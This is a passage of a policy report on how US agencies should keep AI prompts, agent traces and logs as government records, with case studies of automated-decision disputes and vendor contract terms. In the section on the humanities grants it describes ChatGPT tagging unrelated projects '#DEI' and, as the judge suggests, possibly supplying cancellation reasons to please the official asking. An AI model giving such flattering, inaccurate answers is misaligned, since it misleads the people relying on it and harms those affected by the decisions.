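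The memorandum isn't entirely consistent. It also tells system owners to decide which parts of an interaction qualify as official records and to document their criteria and reasoning, which would be unnecessary if every prompt were a record. The most sensible reading is that owners should capture everything first and sort it afterward. Under that reading, the Army would capture the white-paper questions in the Archives' first scenario, and someone would have to give a reason before deleting them.

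Indiana's state archives take a position closer to the Army's. The Indiana Archives and Records Administration's *Artificial Intelligence and Records Management* lists prompts among common AI records and counts work-related conversations as public records even if an employee uses a personal account.

The argument for the Army's approach is that nobody can tell when a prompt is written whether it will matter later. The approach also takes the first decision about what to keep away from the person with the most to hide. A caseworker who asks a chatbot for a plausible reason to deny a claim, then writes the denial from memory, shouldn't be the one to decide that the question was a personal note.

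The case for the Archives' approach is that the law has never required officials to keep every rough note, and a question typed to a chatbot can be just as trivial. An agency that keeps everything also has to search everything whenever someone asks for records. The two positions can coexist because the Archives lets an agency keep more if it decides it needs to. The Army's memorandum has no end date, though the Army planned to review it every year.

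### How long to keep an AI record

An agency may destroy a record only under a schedule that the National Archives has approved. Some schedules are specific to one agency. The General Records Schedules (GRS) cover kinds of records that many agencies have, such as contracts and login files.

GRS 5.2 allows very short retention for two categories of records. Transitory records are those the agency needs for less than 180 days and doesn't need for any financial or legal obligation. The agency can destroy them when they are no longer useful. Intermediary records are those the agency uses to create a later record, and the Archives' AI guidance allows the agency to destroy them once the later record exists.

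That could cause serious harm in the fraud example. If the agent summarizes a claimant's letter and then drafts a notice from the summary, the summary looks like an intermediary record. But if the agent misread the letter, the mistake would be easiest to find in the summary. GRS 5.2 is narrower than the guidance suggests, because it excludes material that an agency needs as evidence of its decision-making. An official who reads only the AI guidance could miss that exclusion.

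For most other AI output, retention depends on the product. An email that AI drafted falls under the schedule for emails, and a report falls under the schedule for reports. Applied to claim 5512, the rules come out roughly like this:

| Material | Likely status | How long to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| The notice that the agent drafted and the agency sent | Record | As long as any other notice in a claim file |
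| The agent's summary of a letter, if it helps explain the decision | Record | With the claim file |
| Login and access files that the agency uses to catch misuse | Record | Until business use ends or, for highly sensitive systems, six years after the password changes or the account closes |
| Cybersecurity event logs | Record | 30 months, under a schedule that is now partly out of date |
| A caseworker's question to a chatbot, never used or shared | Non-record | No minimum |

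The general schedules don't yet cover AI policy documents or data that an agency keeps solely to train AI. An agency can't destroy these records until they have their own schedule, so it keeps them longer, which is a privacy problem when a training set is full of claimants' wage histories.

### Security logs after M-21-31

Agencies also keep logs to detect intruders and investigate break-ins. From 2021, OMB memorandum M-21-31 required them to keep these logs for 12 months in active storage and another 18 months in an archive. That rule no longer applies. OMB rescinded it on May 22, 2026, and replaced it with memorandum M-26-14, OMB's *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026). Agencies must now be able to search these logs immediately for six months and retrieve them for a year. (The memorandum contradicts itself a little, because the highest level of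 its maturity scale that agencies must reach requires only three months of immediate search.)

OMB said that keeping vast quantities of logs without a clear use had proved neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. GAO found that 20 of 23 agencies had missed the old rule's deadline, according to Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026). CyberScoop's *White House charts new course for federal agencies and cybersecurity logging* reported that at least one analyst feared the new rules would do harm.

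The deadlines under the new memorandum start when the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency publishes a technical guide. *CISA Issues Logging Reference Architecture* (Edwards, 2026) reported the guide's publication on August 24. Agencies have 120 days from publication to reach the first level, which includes keeping logs for six months, and 180 days to reach the second, which extends the period to twelve months. The twelve-month requirement therefore takes effect around February 2027.

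*General Records Schedule 3.2* (2023), from the National Archives (NARA), still sets a 30-month retention period for cybersecurity event logs and defines them as the logs that M-21-31 requires. NARA revised several other general schedules in autumn 2026, but its *Newly Approved* list for September 18 to December 4 has no revision of this one.

Keeping security logs for 30 months is the safer course until the Archives resolves whether the 30-month item still applies to them. An agency that wants to delete its logs after a year could argue that the item no longer covers any, since M-21-31 no longer requires any, but it would then need another approved schedule before destroying them. OMB also states that meeting the new minimum doesn't excuse an agency from its records schedules.

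The difference matters to people who complain late. If the agent holds a payment in March 2027 and a lawyer asks about it in June 2028, the entry will still be in a 30-month archive but not in a 12-month one.

Even a complete security log would be enough to answer only part of the lawyer's question. OMB requires logs that identify the account behind an operation and the data that the account accessed or changed. Those logs could show that the agent's account changed the payment status of claim 5512 at 2:15 p.m. OMB's minimum doesn't mention prompts or model outputs, so an agency could meet it without keeping anything that explains the hold. OMB's memorandum excludes national security systems and certain systems of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

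### Freedom of information requests

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. It covers only the records the agency has when it searches and doesn't require the agency to have kept any, so its usefulness depends heavily on retention rules. Once a request arrives, the agency may not destroy the requested records. An agency can easily break this rule when software deletes logs automatically. If a reporter asks on May 4 for the fraud agent's instructions, and the system purges old entries every Sunday, someone has to stop the purge before it next runs.

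Local governments have already released AI logs under state law. *Public Records Act Meets AI* (2026), from the California Special Districts Association (CSDA), describes an investigation in which Cascade PBS journalists obtained the ChatGPT logs of city officials in Washington state. The officials had used ChatGPT to draft mayoral letters, policy documents and emails to constituents, and some of its wording appeared in what they sent. Without the logs, constituents could not have told which sentences the officials wrote themselves.

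The Army tells its staff that they must disclose prompts and AI content they used on official systems for public business in response to FOIA requests. This instruction is broader than the law, which has exemptions, including for personal privacy and internal deliberation. An agency might have to release the agent's general instructions but black out the claimant's wages.

FOIA offices also create AI logs when they use AI to find documents. The Archives suggests that an agency may decide to keep the prompts in the request's case file, because it might have to describe the search to a court. A search for "benefit fraud model" could miss every document that uses only the system's product name, and the requester can't point that out without seeing the prompt.

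### Litigation holds

A party to a lawsuit must preserve relevant information from the time it can reasonably foresee the case, which is often before anyone files it. A litigation hold is an instruction to stop deleting that information. It applies to non-records as well as records, and it overrides a records schedule that would allow their destruction. The Archives' guidance expressly does not cover the exchange of electronic evidence in lawsuits, so even when it treats an audit trail as a non-record, an official must still check for a hold.

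A letter from the claimant's lawyer would clearly require a legal hold for claim 5512. It's less clear whether a hold would be required if a supervisor discovered that Lee had confirmed forty flags in a minute. An agency that stops thousands of payments a year can be nearly certain that someone will sue, but that general expectation doesn't normally oblige it to keep every log forever. So this rule probably wouldn't help the claimant who complained in June, after the logs were deleted on June 1.

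Prompts can be strong evidence. In a case over grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, staff from the Department of Government Efficiency asked ChatGPT whether each grant related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Ascher (2026), in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, explains how the wording helped show an unconstitutional motive for canceling more than 1,400 grants. Because staff relied on the answers, the exchange would probably count as a record under the Archives' test. If staff had deleted the exchange as rough notes, the court would have had a much harder question to decide.

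Agencies also can't assume that a chatbot conversation is confidential just because it concerns legal advice. The National Law Review reports that a court denied attorney-client privilege for a criminal defendant named Heppner's conversations with an AI tool, partly because the tool was not a lawyer. A government attorney using a secure agency system may have a better argument for privilege, but the agency should preserve the conversation while a court decides.

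### The administrative record and AI in rulemaking

When someone challenges a federal rule, the judge usually reviews it on the administrative record, meaning the material that was before the agency when it decided. This record is narrower than what the agency must keep. The *Handbook on Compiling Administrative Records for Informal Rulemaking*, from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises on agency procedure, covers the agency's internal file, the public docket and the record for the court separately. A prompt could belong in the internal file without being part of the record for the court.

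The main disagreement is over drafts and internal debate. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., generally leaves deliberative material out of the administrative record, and courts elsewhere have taken several approaches, according to *Deliberating the Administrative Record and Deliberative Materials*. AI makes deliberative material harder to identify. An instruction to sort public comments by topic looks like a method, which an agency should be able to explain, while an instruction to draft three arguments against a comment looks more like deliberation.

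Whether agencies must keep AI logs as government records became a practical question in 2026. The Transportation Department reportedly planned to have Google's Gemini write proposed rules, and the Treasury Department listed a tool that can identify regulations to rescind and draft regulatory documents, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026). The advocacy group Public Citizen opposes any use of AI in rulemaking (Skerry, 2026). Jones and Ünel, in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, warn that greater efficiency may reduce transparency.

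Others would allow agencies to use AI in rulemaking if they disclose it. Ascher, in *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, describes a comment on a proposed personnel rule that asked the agency for its prompts, the outputs, and how staff used and checked them. The legal argument is that agencies already have to disclose the critical facts behind a proposed rule and explain the assumptions in any computer model they use. Ascher concedes that this argument may not cover every use of AI. A post on Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, similarly argues that an agency relying on AI would have to explain and justify that choice of method. Another Notice & Comment post argues that commercial purchasing rules make it hard to compel vendors to disclose audit logs. Some agencies may therefore lack the material they need to explain their use of AI.

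Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* reports on a July 2026 panel where Lauren McFerran of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute said courts may struggle to tell whether an agency reasoned properly if an AI system's steps are a "black box". This worry seems overstated when officials check the result. Judges normally compare an agency's stated reasons with the evidence rather than examine officials' private thinking, and they can do the same for an AI-drafted paragraph if staff verified every claim in it.

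The worry is stronger when AI has read something that no official has. Suppose a proposed rule attracts 20,000 comments, a model groups them by topic and summarizes each group, and staff read only the summaries. The model puts a hospital's comment with detailed cost figures among the form letters, and the final rule ignores it. The hospital can use the docket to show that the agency received the comment and didn't respond. But only the prompts and the sorting results could show whether the model made a mistake or followed an instruction. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights told the panel that officials could have AI discard any comment that mentions race or gender. A saved prompt would prove or disprove such an accusation, so an honest agency has a reason to keep it even if no court would demand it.

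Cary Coglianese, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, recalled that contractors used to sort comments by photocopying them, cutting them up and putting the pieces into categories. That method had the same weakness, and it would also have been wise to keep the contractor's instructions.

### The case against keeping everything

OMB has acted on the objection about cost, but storing the text of AI logs costs less than having people review it. Government had more than 3.4 million AI users in May 2026, according to FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*. If each of them sent ten prompts on each of 250 working days, that would come to 8.5 billion exchanges a year. At four kilobytes each, the text would take up about 34 terabytes, which is cheap to store. Attachments and agents that take many steps per task would add a lot. If a FOIA request matches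 50,000 exchanges and a reviewer needs one minute for each, the review takes more than 800 hours.

Privacy is a better reason to delete logs. The trace for claim 5512 contains a wage history and two personal letters, so a full log creates a second copy of them outside the claim file, possibly with weaker controls. The Army tells staff to minimize the data they collect and tells system owners to capture every interaction, but it doesn't explain how to do both. One way is to have the log cite the exact version of each document in the claim file. This avoids the second copy but works only if the agency keeps that version.

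A complete archive of officials' prompts would also attract spies. ISOO (2026), the National Archives office that oversees the handling of classified information, prohibits staff from entering classified or controlled information into AI systems that aren't approved for it. Some staff will do it anyway, and the log will then contain another copy of that information. Security staff need to be able to move the entry to a protected system before it is deleted from the log, because deleting it immediately would destroy the evidence of what leaked and who leaked it.

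Keeping chat logs can also discourage candor. An employee who expects every question to end up in a newspaper may stop asking a chatbot to explain a statute, or may ask on a personal phone, where the agency keeps no log. Officials also need some room to test bad ideas before rejecting them. This is a good argument for treating the white-paper research in the Archives' first scenario like rough notes. It doesn't apply to an agent that puts payments on hold, because fear of embarrassment doesn't affect what software does. The benefits agency could delete exploratory chats after a few weeks and keep the trace of every hold at least until the claimant's time to appeal or sue has run out.

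## What past disputes over automated decisions revealed

A trace helps the claimant in claim 5512 only if someone outside the agency eventually sees it. In five real disputes, outsiders learned how a government had reached its decisions, usually after years of effort. Michigan accused unemployed people of fraud, Australia billed welfare recipients for debts they often didn't owe, Idaho cut disability budgets, Houston rated its teachers by a secret method, and federal staff canceled humanities grants with help from ChatGPT.

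Only the humanities dispute involved the kind of AI that agencies are now quickly adopting. Michigan and Australia used fixed rules written by people. The lawyer Raymond Sun said in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* that Robodebt, the Australian scheme, "was not technically an AI system". Idaho and Houston used statistical models fitted to past data. OMB's definition of AI might cover those models today, depending on how that year's instructions treat regression.

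### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The system compared benefit claims with employers' records and sent a questionnaire to anyone it flagged. According to Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*, the questionnaire went to a mailbox on the benefits website that people may have had no reason to check, and they had ten days to answer. A letter charging them with fraud followed. After a 30-day appeal period, the system began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. The agency later acknowledged that most cases went through all these steps without human review.

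One method used by Michigan's unemployment insurance system was bound to produce false accusations of fraud. Suppose a worker earns $6,500 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses the job, and claims benefits for the other seven weeks. The employer reports only the quarterly total. The system spreads that total evenly, at $500 a week, so the worker seems to have hidden seven weeks of wages. By May 2017 the agency had overturned 6,872 fraud findings in one round of review. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributed 72 percent of them to this averaging. The US Department of Labor had already disallowed the practice by then.

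Records that the Detroit Free Press obtained under Michigan's freedom of information law also pointed to a major fault in importing data, which meant that MiDAS often accused people without all the information it needed. Government Technology reported this in *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*.

The 93 percent in that headline is the best-known figure about MiDAS, but it comes from a partial review. US Representative Sander Levin had requested an inquiry, and the state had checked 22,427 of about 53,600 cases, as the Associated Press (2017) reported. The completed review gives a better figure. According to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), the state looked again at 62,784 cases in which it had imposed a fraud penalty and the person had not appealed:

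| Who made the original finding | Cases | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85 percent (about 34,000) |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44 percent (about 9,900) |

Investigators had handled the cases in the second row, and the state still reversed nearly half of the findings. A record that an investigator had handled a case would therefore have been poor evidence that the person had committed fraud. The gap between the two rows' reversal rates doesn't measure how much the investigators helped, because the agency may have sent them different kinds of cases.

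A reversal didn't always mean that the person owed nothing. The agency maintained that in most reversals people had received benefits they weren't entitled to, but without intending fraud, though it had an interest in saying so. Even by that account, the fraud findings had a basic flaw, because fraud requires intent and a mismatch between two wage figures is weak evidence of it. Even if MiDAS had logged every mismatch perfectly, those records would not have shown intent.

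The agency could have discovered the problem by rechecking ten automatic findings at random. If 85 percent of the findings were wrong, that sample would have had a 99 percent chance of including at least six mistakes. The checker would have needed to apply the standards of the later review, because repeating the averaging would have confirmed the false findings.

Michigan stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015, reassigned the head of the unemployment agency in January 2017, and began refunding more than $20.8 million. A lawsuit led to a further $20 million settlement. By then the people affected had waited nearly nine years, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024).

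### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme also averaged income, but over a longer period. Australian law based welfare payments on what a person earned in each fortnight. From 2015, the Department of Human Services took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the fortnights of employment, often the whole year. It then compared the result with what the person had reported at the time. If the person couldn't explain a difference, the department raised a debt and could add a 10 percent penalty. A student who worked only in the summer could therefore appear to have unreported wages for the rest of the year.

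The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry that could compel evidence, contrasted the scheme with earlier practice in its overview, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). Compliance officers used to review about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year and could ask employers for details. Under Robodebt, the department planned to pursue 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, mostly online, and left it to recipients to disprove them. Some had to account for wages from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. The department deliberately left the compliance division's phone number out of its letters to make people respond online. Only about 40 percent of people in the 2015 pilots got in touch, so officials had good reason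 to expect that most debts would be raised without a response from the recipient.

Officials also knew that averaging was inaccurate. In 2014 the department's analysis found that just over 95 percent of averaged debts differed from the amounts that staff worked out by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Some of those differences may have been small, but after that result no one should have sent out bills based on averages alone.

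That same year, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. Human Services responded by removing the references to averaging from a brief to the minister. The March 2015 proposal to a Cabinet committee didn't mention averaging either, and stated that the way the government assessed income would not change.

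The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme had little direct evidence about what officials did, so it had to piece events together from emails, briefs and other documents. Staff of the two departments discussed the idea for the scheme at several meetings in October 2014 without an agenda or minutes. Later the government hired the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers to help with the scheme's problems, but never took delivery of its critical report. The government produced more than 958,000 documents for the commission, and 115 witnesses testified.

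In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, wrongly concluded that Robodebt was operating consistently with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior Social Services official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation, and that a Human Services manager had intentionally misled Social Services staff while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct. Neither official will be prosecuted as a result of the findings, because their key admissions to the commission aren't admissible in criminal proceedings and the rest of the evidence was too weak to prove an offense beyond reasonable doubt.

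The Ombudsman's conclusion probably did harm, since the scheme resumed afterward and ran for more than two years. It ended in November 2019, soon after the Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the averaging broke the law. Although the scheme was meant to save money, the government had to repay around 400,000 people, according to CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal*, and AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) puts the total cost at 565 million Australian dollars.

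The Royal Commission recommended that agencies make their business rules and algorithms available for independent experts to examine. It also recommended that the Ombudsman keep a log of communications with any agency under investigation, and that an agency that leaves legal advice in draft document why within three months. The Australian Government accepted 56 recommendations in full or in principle.

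### Idaho's disability budgets and Houston's teacher scores

People in Idaho and Houston received a number that affected their lives but no usable explanation of it. Both groups argued that this denied them due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure before the government takes away something a person is entitled to.

Idaho's health department gave adults with developmental disabilities a yearly budget for care that let them live at home or in the community. It calculated each budget with a formula based on an assessment of the person's needs. In 2011 the department changed the formula, and many budgets fell, some sharply. Its notices to participants gave the new amount but not the reason for it. When their lawyers asked how the formula worked, the department replied that it was a trade secret.

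The participants sued in 2012, in K.W. v. Armstrong, and the federal court made the department disclose the formula, which let their experts examine how the state had built it. Richard Eppink, the American Civil Liberties Union lawyer who brought the case, later recalled that the state had thrown out about two-thirds of its historical records because of data entry errors and figures that made no sense. The state's own tests had also found unexplained differences between regions. In March 2016 the judge ruled that the budget system was unconstitutional because it produced arbitrary results and gave people too little information to challenge them. In a settlement the following year, the department agreed to develop a new system.

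The most damaging evidence concerned the development data and the early tests, which now belong in an impact assessment and a test report. None of the evidence required a log of individual decisions. An independent reviewer who read such documents in 2011 would have had good grounds to object before anyone lost care.

Houston's school district bought its teacher scores from SAS, a private software company. SAS's model estimated how much a teacher's students had improved on standardized tests compared with what their earlier results predicted. The district could use a low score as a reason to end a teacher's employment. SAS kept its method secret, so teachers couldn't check their own scores, and the district didn't check them either.

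The teachers' union and several teachers sued in 2014. Under a court confidentiality order, their expert got far more access to the company's code than any teacher had, but still couldn't reproduce the scores. The case, Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District, also revealed that the district wouldn't readily correct a known mistake. Each score depended on everyone else's, so fixing one meant paying the company to rerun the whole analysis, which might change other teachers' scores.

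In May 2017 the court let the due process claim go to trial and rejected the teachers' other claims. The district settled that October, before any trial, and agreed not to use the scores to dismiss teachers as long as nobody could verify them. The court therefore never ruled that secret algorithms are unconstitutional, although people sometimes cite the decision as if it had.

The judge handled the trade secret sensibly. He reasoned that a company may be entitled to keep its method secret, but that the public agency should then stop using it to make such serious decisions.

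### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

In early April 2025 the government canceled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), worth over $100 million. Scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and seven grant recipients sued. *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026) describes in detail how staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) chose the grants.

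NEH employees had already rated active grants' connection to DEI and related topics as low, medium, high or "not applicable". Justin Fox, a DOGE staff member with no background in the humanities or grant administration, wanted to find more grants to cancel in the "not applicable" group. He gave ChatGPT each grant's short description from a spreadsheet and asked whether it related "at all to DEI". He told it to answer factually in under 120 characters, beginning with "Yes" or "No". Fox didn't define DEI and admitted that he wasn't sure how ChatGPT understood the term. He and his colleague Nate Cavanaugh didn't read the grant applications.

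ChatGPT answered "Yes" for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes. Its explanation summarized the project, didn't mention diversity, and ended with the tag "#DEI". It also answered "Yes" for a project to recover damaged ancient texts attributed to Moses, because they would shed light on Jewish thought. For a plan to digitize old books with movable flaps, it cited "inclusivity in digitization efforts". Fox copied the answers into a column headed "DEI Rationale" in the lists of grants to cancel.

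McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them to please him. That's possible, but testing it would require the chat logs. If Fox put all the descriptions into one long conversation, earlier requests could have influenced later answers. If he started a new conversation each time, the model had no earlier requests to draw on, and the words "at all" are a likelier cause, since almost any book about people relates to diversity in some way.

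ChatGPT's answers mattered less than they might seem to. DOGE put about 1,477 grants on its lists to cancel, and only about 40 of the grants awarded under President Biden survived. Michael McDonald, the acting chair of the NEH, asked Fox to spare projects whose listed rationale made clear that they had no DEI component, but Fox and Cavanaugh refused. A grant could therefore be canceled even if ChatGPT had answered "No," and an auditor who studied only the model's error rate would have misunderstood how the grants came to be canceled.

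The official paperwork was misleading too. Every termination notice carried McDonald's typed signature, but he testified that he hadn't typed it, and DOGE staff sent the notices from addresses outside the NEH. Nobody had told him that ChatGPT wrote the rationales. The April 1 version of the notice accused recipients of failing to comply with the terms of their grants, although nobody had found that any of them had failed to do so. If the NEH had logged only "terminated, approved by M. McDonald", the entry would have matched the notices but named the wrong decision-maker. In an email to Fox on April 1, McDonald had called it "your decision".

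The government first gave the court 27 documents as the complete record of its decision. They contained nothing about ChatGPT, keyword searches, or who had applied what criteria. In December 2025 the judge ruled that the record was incomplete and allowed discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant evidence. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, and Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald testified under oath. The prompts and answers did not come out until then. McMahon found that the government had not searched in good faith and had misrepresented the first batch as complete.

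The effect of the new evidence is unusually easy to see because the same judge had ruled on the case before discovery. At that stage she didn't know about ChatGPT, but she already thought the plaintiffs would probably win their free speech claim. She also found that they hadn't shown they were likely to win on their argument that DOGE had acted without legal authority. After discovery she accepted both arguments, along with a claim of unconstitutional discrimination that the plaintiffs had added in the meantime. She ruled for them on May 7, 2026, and permanently barred the government from enforcing the mass termination, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

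This is probably the clearest case so far of a court relying on officials' exchanges with a chatbot. The 2026 inspector general reviews at the Small Business Administration, the Department of Agriculture and the IRS dealt mostly with missing inventory entries, risk labels and data checks. These gaps are more basic, because an agency has to know it has a system before anyone can dispute its logs.

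### What better logs would have changed

| Case | How the system worked | What was missing | What brought the facts out | Would better logs have exposed the problem sooner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | Fixed rules | Weekly wages, complete data, evidence of intent | A congressman's request, press records requests, a state review | Yes, if anyone had sampled the findings |
| Robodebt | Fixed rules | Minutes of meetings, honest advice to Cabinet | A royal commission | Probably not, because officials knew |
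| Idaho | Formula fitted to past data | Reasons for each budget, sound development data | A court order to disclose the formula | A little, but a proper review before launch would have done more |
| Houston | Vendor's statistical model | Any way to check a score | A lawsuit and an expert witness | Only if teachers could have used them |
| Humanities grants | Language model and staff judgment | Criteria, prompts, the real decision-maker | Court-ordered discovery | Yes for the method, but not for the lack of authority |

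Logs would have helped most in Michigan. For each finding, they could have recorded whether MiDAS used weekly or averaged wages, which data had failed to load, and whether the person had opened the questionnaire. Staff could then have seen within weeks that thousands of people were failing to answer messages they had never opened. Once the Department of Labor disallowed averaging, staff could have identified every finding that depended on it with a single search. Instead, the state was still finishing its review of tens of thousands of cases two years after it stopped the automatic findings.

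In Robodebt, by contrast, a complete log would have shown a computer dividing income evenly over fortnights, as its designers intended. The department had measured the method's inaccuracy before launch, and its sister department had warned about the law. Better records of meetings and legal advice might have helped, because an official who has to sign a note explaining why the lawyers are wrong may reconsider. But people who were willing to mislead the Ombudsman could also have written misleading minutes.

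The humanities case had failures of both kinds. A log of the prompts would have revealed the crude sorting method months earlier, but it would not have made the cancellations lawful. The judge found that Congress had given DOGE no power over these grants, so the cancellations would have been unlawful even if Fox had read every application carefully or used a far better model.

There is still a case for logging where the main failure is one of law or will, because officials find it harder to deny what they did when their own words survive. Emails and spreadsheets made denial harder in the humanities and Robodebt cases, but both times outsiders needed the power to compel the government to hand them over. Carney, in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, argues that Australia's reforms better protect individual rights but do little about the more powerful structural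 causes of such harm. A log of calculations is even further removed from those causes, such as the demand for budget savings that drove Robodebt.

The risk review rules in M-25-21 wouldn't necessarily cover another system like MiDAS, because OMB doesn't count fixed rules as AI. If a federal benefits agency replaced its fraud model with a simple wage-mismatch rule, the agency would no longer need an AI inventory entry or an AI impact assessment for it, even though using the rule could still lead the agency to falsely accuse thousands of people.

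## What contractors must supply

The benefits agency has to answer for the hold on claim 5512 even if it owns none of the software. Suppose it bought the agent from an integrator, a company that combines other firms' products into a working system. The integrator runs the agent on a cloud company's servers and sends each request to a language model that a third company built and hosts. When the claimant complains, the agency has the claim file and the notice. But the integrator has the agent's instructions and the log of its steps, the cloud company has the login records, and the model's developer knows which version answered on March 3. The agency has a contract only with the integrator, and the claimant has no contract with any of the three companies.

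Houston's school district similarly couldn't check or correct its teacher scores without going back to the vendor. An agency can avoid this fairly cheaply by asking for the evidence before it signs, while the vendor still wants the sale. Once the contract is running, each new demand is a contract change that the vendor can charge for or refuse.

### What OMB tells agencies to ask for

OMB issued memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, on the same day in April 2025 as M-25-21. It covers more than language models, so it applies to both the statistical model that flagged claim 5512 and the agent that placed the hold. OMB tells agencies to address ownership of data and intellectual property in the contract, and to stop vendors from training commercial models on nonpublic government data without consent. Agencies should also secure the access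 they need to monitor the system and carry out the minimum practices, and the right to take their data elsewhere. Because these instructions are addressed to agencies, a vendor has no obligations under M-25-22 until a contracting officer writes them into the contract.

In December 2025 OMB issued memorandum M-26-04, which carries out a presidential order against ideological bias in language models and sets two levels of transparency. At the basic level, an agency asks the vendor for its acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way to report bad outputs, and a model, system or data card (a summary of how the developer built and tested the product). At the enhanced level, it also asks about training, test results, the controls available to the agency, and changes that other companies made to the model. The last item is useful when the agency buys the model through an integrator rather than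 directly from the developer. Neither level covers individual decisions, so a system card does not show how the product handled a particular claim.

### GSA's clause on language models

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs shared contracts that many agencies use to buy technology, has gone further and written the terms itself. It circulated the first version of clause 552.239-7001 in January 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), and the second in March. It published the third for formal comment in June, in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). GSA announced the final clause on September 28, and it took effect on October 19, as the law firm Covington notes.

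The clause is a class deviation, which means GSA changed its purchasing rules by memorandum and will go through formal rulemaking later. Under the general rules in GSA's memorandum RGO-2026-01, a deviation lasts until GSA rescinds it or writes it into the regulation. *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026) also lets contracting officers add new terms to an existing contract, but only "with appropriate consideration", so the vendor normally gets something in return. A benefits agency that bought its agent in 2025 might therefore have to pay for rights that a new customer gets automatically.

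According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), GSA applies the clause when the government buys a chatbot, an agent or another product in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. The March draft covered all AI. The final clause would apply to the benefits agency's agent but probably not to the statistical score that triggered it.

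GSA also extended the clause to AI in office software. The June draft excluded language models in common commercial products such as word processors, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) reports that the final clause expressly covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools. The change matters for an agency whose staff use an office assistant to write the reasons for denying a claim.

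A contractor's internal use of AI generally falls outside the clause unless the contracting officer decides otherwise. For example, an agency might hire a firm to review claims by hand, and the firm's staff might use their own chatbot to summarize the claimants' letters. The agency would then receive what looks like a human judgment and might have no right to see how AI contributed to it. A contracting officer who suspects this could happen should apply the clause to the firm's own tools from the start.

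### Notices, tests and subcontractors

A contractor must tell the contracting officer within 72 hours about a material violation of the clause, such as a subcontractor training its model on claimants' letters. The notice wouldn't help much with claim 5512, because an agent can misread a letter without violating the clause.

The notice about changes is more useful. A contractor has seven calendar days to report a material change that increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes the answers less accurate. It must describe the change, its purpose, how it evaluated the change and what harm it found. But *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) points out that the seven days start when the contractor identifies the change. If an update on March 1 makes the agent worse at reading letters and the contractor notices on April 20, a notice on April 27 is on time, even though the agent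 has been placing holds for eight weeks by then. The agency's own monthly check could catch the problem sooner, and the notice should prompt the agency to review earlier decisions.

Before it replaces a model, the contractor must also make reasonable efforts to let the agency try the new one alongside the old, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. If another company controls the retirement date, the contractor has only to pass on the news within five business days and do its best to arrange access to the successor. (A retired model also limits what an investigator can replay.)

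GSA reserves the government's right to run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and anything else it chooses. The tests run on the product as the agency's staff use it, which gives better evidence than a vendor's demonstration of the model alone. The March draft required the contractor to provide the tools for these tests, but the contractor must now make its best efforts to provide them. The government can also suspend use of the model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor had dealt with performance problems.

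Companies that have no contract with the agency hold much of the evidence. GSA therefore requires the contractor to pass the clause down to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor a language model that processes government data. The contractor shows compliance through its agreements with those subcontractors, their attestations and a record of its own due diligence.

An attestation is a written statement from a company with an interest in the answer, so by the auditors' test it is weak evidence unless other evidence supports it. A due diligence file can be much stronger evidence. If the integrator asked the model's developer for a sample trace, checked that it contained the prompts and saved the result, an auditor can examine that result. A questionnaire with "yes" beside "Do you keep logs?" adds little to the attestation.

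### Who owns the vendor's logs

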